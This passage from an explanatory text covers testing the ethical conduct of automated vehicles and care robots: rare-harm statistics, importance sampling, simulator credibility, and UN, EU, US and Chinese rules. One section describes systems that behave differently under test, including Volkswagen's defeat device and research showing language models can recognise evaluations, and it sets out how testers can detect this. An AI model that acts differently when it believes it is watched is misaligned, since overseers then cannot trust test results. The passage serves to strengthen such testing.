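- They can keep one measure out of training. EthicAR's training cost underestimates the risk of close passes, for instance, so measuring the passing distance would expose a fault that the cost conceals.
- They can recalculate the scores with a different injury formula or a different prediction of traffic. If the ranking changes, it depended on the original choice.
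- They can have another team write the test scenarios and keep them from the people who train the system.
- They can ask independent raters to watch recorded runs without knowing which version they are seeing. Some of the raters should be people in the position of those affected, such as cyclists.

Raters agree easily about plain facts. Three people watched 100 of Chang and colleagues' recorded runs, and their majority judgement about harm matched the simulator's result in 98. It is harder to agree on whether a car passed a cyclist inconsiderately. Engineers should publish the spread of ratings, because an average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone gave a middling rating or that drivers approved and cyclists were frightened.

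### How many clean runs are enough

Raters can watch a few hundred runs, but a serious injury may happen once in ten million. Suppose each run has the same probability p of harm, and n independent runs end without any. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
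|---|---|
| 100, MoralityGym's default | 3 in 100 |
| 750, the number of rule tests for the rehabilitation robot | 1 in 250 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

At ten seconds each, 30 million runs take one computer nine and a half years, or a thousand computers three and a half days. A system whose true failure rate is 1 in 20 million, half the permitted rate, can still fail the test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30 million runs. If one failure occurs, engineers need about 47 million runs in total to support the same claim. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and must start counting again.

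The runs must also be independent, and scenarios must occur in the same proportions as in real use. Repeating one scenario in a deterministic simulator adds no evidence. Even if no run contains a violation, the evidence is weaker for groups that appear less often. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of the 30 million runs, the bound for them is based on 300,000 runs and is only 1 in 100,000.

#### Importance sampling

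Engineers can estimate a small rate from fewer runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. This method is called importance sampling. Each run counts with the weight

`probability of its conditions in real use / probability in the simulation`

Suppose a cyclist swerves sharply in 1 of every 10,000 real passes. Engineers simulate 10,000 passes and include a swerve in half of them. Each run with a swerve has a weight of `0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002`. If 50 of those runs end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated rate is

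`50 · 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001`

This is one collision per million passes. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many collisions.

The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of swerves. If cyclists really swerve ten times as often, the true rate is ten times as high. The runs without a swerve leave a larger uncertainty. Each has a weight of about 2, so a single collision among them would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 runs without a collision show only that such collisions happen in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 passes. The figure of one in a million therefore covers only collisions caused by swerves, and engineers need other evidence about causes they have not thought of.

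A search for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, does not measure how often a system fails. If a search finds 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the car would crash in 4% of passes, because the program kept choosing conditions that made a collision more likely. A better search program might find 80 with the same car. Weighting the runs usually cannot correct this, because the program chooses each run based on earlier ones and may never try most situations. But engineers can use the failures to decide which conditions to simulate more often, and then draw new runs with known probabilities.

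### What to compare the system with

Even an exact rate of harm, such as an automated car injuring 6 people per 100 million kilometres, does not show whether a system is good enough.

| Comparator | Injuries per 100 million km | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 10 | Would replacing human drivers reduce injuries? |
| Careful driver | 4 | Does the car meet the standard we expect of a person? |
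| Same car without its ethical component | 7 | Does the component help? |

The car passes the first and third comparisons and fails the second. The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at a phone. A careful driver is a better standard for how a car should behave around a cyclist, but someone has to define "careful", and crash records seldom show which drivers were careful. For a care robot, the equivalents are typical care, good care and the same robot without its rules, and typical care is also a low standard in an understaffed home.

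A human baseline also needs enough runs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an older driving benchmark with 500 simulated scenarios. GPT-4, writing short driving programs, completed 72.4% of them and had a collision rate of 4.1%, while the human baseline completed 98.0% and had no collisions. If the human drove each scenario once, we can infer only that the human collision rate is below about 0.6%. People may also drive differently in a simulator because mistakes there hurt nobody.

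Of the three comparisons, only the one with the same system minus its ethical component isolates the component's effect. It is most informative when both versions run in the same scenarios. Suppose that in 10,000 scenarios both versions harm someone in 40, only the version without the component does so in 12, and only the version with it does so in 3. The 40 shared failures are not evidence of a difference in either direction. If the component had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the component probably helps. Engineers should still replay the 3 scenarios in which only the version with the component harmed someone. If all three victims were cyclists, the lower total would hide a shift of risk onto the people least protected from it.

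## Judging whether the simulation can be believed

Suppose three simulated cyclists are harmed only when engineers switch on a car's ethical component. The component may be at fault, or the cyclists may have ridden into a gap that no real cyclist would enter. Engineers cannot tell which from the scores alone, so they also have to test the simulation itself.

### Where the errors come from

In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, errors can come from four parts of the simulation.

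| Part | Possible error | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The simulated camera always sees the cyclist, while the real one loses them in low sun | Film a real scene and compare it with the simulated camera's version |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated car stops in 12 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 15 | Brake a real car on a test track |
| Harm estimates | The injury formula is too low for cyclists | Compare it with medical records from crashes that nobody used to fit it |
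| Simulated people | The simulated cyclist rides straight on, while a real one brakes or moves to the kerb | Watch people near real vehicles, for weeks as well as minutes |

Sensors and vehicle physics are the easiest parts of a simulation to check because engineers can repeat a scenario on a test track. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a real automated car and a dummy pedestrian. On the track, 93.3% of runs were safe when the scenario had been safe in simulation, and 62.5% were unsafe when it had been unsafe in simulation. The simulator was useful for choosing what to try on the track, but about one in fifteen of its safe results was wrong. That error matters a great deal to anyone who uses clean simulated runs to claim a failure rate of one in ten million. The track runs also did not test how a living pedestrian responds to the car.

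A simulated robot can fail about as often as a physical one but for different reasons. When two people were heading for the hole, Winfield's physical robot failed to save each of them in about two thirds of the runs on average, close to the 72% that the later grid model gave for one of them. The physical robot failed because of noise and lack of time, whereas the simulated robot failed because of a bad first move. Correcting that move would greatly improve the simulated robot's results but might not help the physical robot at all.

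An error in the harm estimates matters most when it affects one group more than others. In the earlier comparison of two overtaking manoeuvres, squeezing past within the lane had an estimated 6 injuries per million passes, 5 of them to cyclists. Crossing the lines had 7, with 3 to cyclists. If the estimates include only half of the cyclists' injuries, the true totals are 11 for squeezing past and 10 for crossing the lines, which reverses the ranking.

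### Simulated people who do not react

Errors about people matter most for ethics because they affect what the car's conduct does to those people, which is what most ethical norms are about. Errors about friction, by contrast, affect whether the car stops where its planner intended.

In the simulations for *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the other vehicles do not react to the car. At the T-junction where the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, a real driver might have braked, sounded the horn or sped up to close the gap. The study also leaves out collisions between other road users, so the car's risk score does not change if it makes one driver brake and a second driver runs into the first. The finding that a car can protect others by accepting slightly more risk therefore applies to traffic that does not react to the car.

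Three kinds of behaviour cannot appear in such a simulation:

- **Yielding.** Other drivers never make room, so a car that depends on their courtesy may seem dangerous, and one that waits for a perfect gap may seem wise.
- **Intimidation.** Nobody steps back from a car that creeps towards a crossing, so nobody loses their turn.
- **Exploitation.** Nobody learns that a cautious car always gives way.

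When people exploit a system's caution, injuries can rise even though the software hasn't changed. Suppose a car fails to stop in time for 1 in 100 of the pedestrians who step out close in front of it. If 2 in every 1,000 pedestrians step out like this, the car hits 2 in every 100,000. Once people learn that the car brakes for everyone, perhaps 50 in every 1,000 step out, and it hits 50 in every 100,000.

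Simulated people who react can also mislead testers. If every simulated pedestrian steps back when a car creeps forward, the car finishes its journey quickly and without collisions, and a program trained in that simulation will learn to bully pedestrians. Testers should therefore use several models of people, including some who freeze, some who insist on their right of way and some who change with experience. They should also record what people had to do to stay safe, such as braking, waiting or stepping back. If the ranking of two policies depends on which plausible model of people is used, the simulation has not shown which policy is better.

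Observations of real traffic can rule out some models. Of the 96 overtaking vehicles measured from a bicycle in city traffic, 32 passed at less than 152 cm. Allowing for sampling error, the true share for such measurements lies between about 24% and 43%. A simulator in which 10% of drivers pass that close is therefore wrong for those streets, even if its average distance is right. Before comparing the shares, the tester must discard simulated passes outside the real sensor's range, because the sensor would have missed real passes at those distances. A simulator that meets this test has realistic overtaking drivers, but its cyclists may still be unrealistic.

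### Qualifying a simulator

Until the autumn of 2026, no internationally agreed way to judge a whole virtual test environment existed, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. On 7 October, ISO (2026), the international standards body, published ISO/PAS 34506, a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It sets criteria and procedures for assessing such an environment in both open-loop and closed-loop configurations.

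In an open-loop test, the system's output does not affect what happens next. For example, engineers can feed a recorded street into the simulated camera and compare the result with the real camera's. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next. Engineers need a closed-loop test to check whether a simulated cyclist reacts realistically to the car.

Highways News reports that the scheme qualifies an environment at three levels, namely its performance, the process of developing it and the way people use it. An assessor could apply them to the overtaking scenario like this:

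1. **Define the use.** The developer wants to compare two overtaking policies on dry rural roads at up to 50 km/h.
2. **Set the tolerance before seeing results.** If the policies differ by 20 cm in passing distance, an error of 30 cm is too large, unless it affects both policies equally.
3. **Check performance.** Engineers compare the simulated sensors with recordings, then repeat a sample of complete runs on a track and compare distances, speeds and outcomes.
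4. **Check the development process.** The supplier shows how it tested each version, which faults it knows about and what data it used.
5. **Check the use.** The assessor confirms that the testers understand the settings and have stayed within the qualified conditions. A night-time run in rain would fall outside them.

The ISO document does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor and vehicle models, or the performance of the driving system. A developer with a qualified simulation environment therefore still needs separate evidence that its pedestrian model is realistic and that the car drives well.

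The specification was written for road vehicles, though its principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft too. For a simulated nursing home, the equivalent of a track test would be observing how residents respond to a real watch. Schicktanz and colleagues proposed simulation partly to spare residents harmful early trials, so this observation would have to come late and be done carefully.

### What the UN rules require

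Two UN instruments make the credibility of simulators a legal matter. UN Regulation No. 185 applies to countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the new framework on 24 June 2026.

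That report expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft is adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global regulation does not bind anyone directly, because each country decides through its own procedures whether to use it.

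Both instruments rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and safety case, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs on testing from Regulation No. 185. The manufacturer must explain how it finds and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must also state how it measures coverage of the operational design domain (the conditions the vehicle is built for) and what target it set. Assessors then judge the virtual, track and real-world results together. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven are not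 evidence. That claim goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which count real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence.

The draft global regulation has more on the simulator itself. In London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro lists what manufacturers must document:

- the scope, limitations and assumptions of their simulation software
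- the sources of uncertainty, with numerical estimates of the error
- an explanation of any difference between simulated and real results

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June, would state the duty to document scope and limitations separately for each set of simulation tools. The quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk, with no required level of realism. This is sensible, since a crude model can be good enough to find a software crash, but it leaves assessors to decide how much error is too much. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a May workshop about virtual testing in vehicle rules more widely, where uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility had still to be agreed.

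ISO/PAS 34506 gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for showing that a simulation environment is fit for its purpose. A manufacturer can submit the result as evidence under Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

#### Safety or ethical conduct?

The UN conduct requirements are about safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes several: the system must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, and must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. None of these covers how to share risk between a passenger and a cyclist, or whether a car may frighten people into giving way.

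Defining the safety terms still involves ethical choices. Severity could mean the total harm or the harm to the worst-off person, and the best manoeuvre can depend on which definition is used. "Unreasonable risk" also implies that someone has decided which risks are reasonable, and for whom.

The regulators met one openly moral question in May, when an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the proposal would require cars to respond to insects. UNECE records that the experts postponed the matter to a later meeting. The answer affects simulation because a tester who does not count animals as road users may not score what happens to them.

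### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The Commission amended them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Assessors judge simulation tools by their capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, covers this assessment in a separate appendix.

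The regulation, as adopted in 2022, also contains some explicit ethical requirements. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also must not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. The selfish planner in Geisslinger's comparison would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement. Neither requirement specifies how to divide the small risks of an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

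The United States helped draft the global regulation, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, invited public comment on it in January in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own rules, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that it was working on required "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes, but a manufacturer that knows exactly what a test involves can tune a vehicle to it.

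In August, China approved its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that regulators also introduced standards on simulation testing during the year. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

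China requires a system to be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, and the UN rules use a competent human driver as their benchmark. In a simulation, that driver is also a model, so errors in modelling people can affect the standard as well as the system's score. For example, if the modelled driver reacts half a second too slowly, the automated car has an easier standard to meet.

### Continuing the test on public roads

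Simulators and test tracks cannot reproduce everything that happens in traffic, so regulators also use evidence from the road. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval has turned this practice into an experiment on the public. He identifies three changes in the EU regulation. Operational design domains limit where a car may drive itself. Scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of its internal mechanisms. On-road testing and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between testing and use.

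Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the risks and uncertainties. Authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market. Passengers choose to ride in the cars, but other road users, such as cyclists, become test subjects without agreeing to it.

The case for road testing is that it can provide facts that nothing else can. For example, a simulator can't show how a town's cyclists will treat automated cars after six months. Delay also means more injuries if the cars would injure fewer people than human drivers do.

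The strength of this case depends on what the test is meant to find. If 50 cars each overtake 40 cyclists a day, they make 2,000 passes. If 1 pass in 1,000 frightens the cyclist, there will be about two such events a day, and engineers will soon see a pattern. If 1 pass in 10 million causes a serious injury, they would wait almost 14 years on average for the first. A small fleet can therefore provide enough data to correct the model of how people react, but not enough to establish a low injury rate. This is a reason to run a limited trial, with published stopping rules and an easy way for cyclists to report what happened, rather than a large release justified as research.

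Near misses and short following distances can give earlier warning. The European Commission presented UN experts with a test of such measures on recordings of human driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results support using the same measures in simulation and on the road, but automated cars may crash in ways that people do not.

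### Systems that behave differently under test

Even a realistic simulator gives misleading results if a system behaves differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known physical example. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that their software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emission controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

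Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learned policy can depend on test conditions by accident. If simulated cyclists always slow down just before they swerve, the policy may learn to use the slowing as a warning. It will then do well in every simulated run and fail with a real cyclist who swerves without slowing down.

General-purpose AI models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, on the same scale from guesswork to perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an AI model using tools to do a task. Current models are much more capable than the ones tested.

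A model's ability to recognise a test matters for robots controlled by a language or vision-language model, such as the simulated arm that had to decide whether to close a microwave door on a cat. A household simulator looks artificial, and a dangerous instruction in a tidy scene may look like a test. Recognising a test does not by itself change what a model does, and Needham's experiment measured only recognition. A conventional motion planner with a fixed cost function can behave differently in a test only if a programmer builds that in or its inputs differ.

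Testers can look for such a difference by changing the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. They can run one scenario in two simulators with different graphics, replace generated pictures with photographs, or repeat the scenario with a real robot and a dummy. If a robot refuses dangerous orders in 70% of the artificial scenes and 50% of the realistic ones, the developer should rely on the 50% figure until someone has explained the gap.

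Comparing test records with logs from ordinary operation is also useful. If a car leaves cyclists 1.8 metres of space on the track but 1.4 metres in similar traffic on the road, the track result is not good evidence of how it drives on the road. Under Regulation No. 185, assessors can choose their own confirmatory scenarios, including some at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. UNECE notes that these tests may be virtual. A surprise scenario in the manufacturer's simulator can expose a system tuned to known situations, but not one that depends on quirks of that simulator. To detect that dependence, the assessor needs to test the system on a track, on a road or in another simulator.

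### When earlier evidence expires

Evidence gathered before deployment applies to one version of a system, in particular places, among people with particular habits. When any of these changes, engineers have to work out which results depended on it.

| Change | What no longer holds | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| An edited rule | Checks and proofs that used the old rule | Conflict checks on the whole set, then every scenario the rule can affect |
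| A retrained network | All results that depended on its output | The full scenario set and a sample of track runs |
| A new camera or new brakes | Comparisons with the old equipment | Sensor or braking tests, then scenarios with narrow margins |
| A new city or care home | The frequency of events and the model of local people | Local observation, new scenarios and the estimated rate of harm |
| People grow used to the machine | The model of how they react | Observation, then scenarios that depend on reactions |
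| A new version of the simulator | Its qualification | The comparison runs with known real results |

Software updates are the most frequent change. A Dutch proposal to UN experts in October would regulate AI through how each manufacturer manages data, development and changes, partly so that updated models would not each need a new approval. This would let a manufacturer repair a dangerous fault quickly. But a manufacturer cannot tell from good management alone what a retrained network will do, so it still has to run the tests, whether or not an authority has to approve the result.

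Those tests are hard to limit when one network does everything from perception to steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan, in a paper for the same UN work, said it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions and hard to reproduce their behaviour. When engineers change a separate rule about cyclists, they can trace where the software uses it. But training a single network on cyclists may also change how the car treats wheelchair users, so engineers need to repeat all the tests.

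Engineers can reweight old simulation runs for a new city if cyclists there make the same kinds of swerve but more or less often. If cyclists there swerve to avoid tram rails, a movement that the old runs don't contain, engineers need new runs, because reweighting cannot add it.

Conditions can also change within a city. According to Claims Journal, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A road layout can go out of date within a day, so the scenario set has to include temporary changes from the start.

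When a norm changes, the old logs are still an accurate record of what the machine did, and engineers can score them again. If a country raises the minimum distance for overtaking a cyclist from 1 metre to 1.5, engineers can use the existing logs to count how many passes now break the law. If they then program the car to leave more room, it will move further into the opposite lane, so they must rerun the scenarios with oncoming traffic as well as those with cyclists. Similarly, if a care home resident withdraws consent to location tracking, the robot may lose the information it used to find them after a fall, and engineers then have to retest the emergency response along with the privacy rule.
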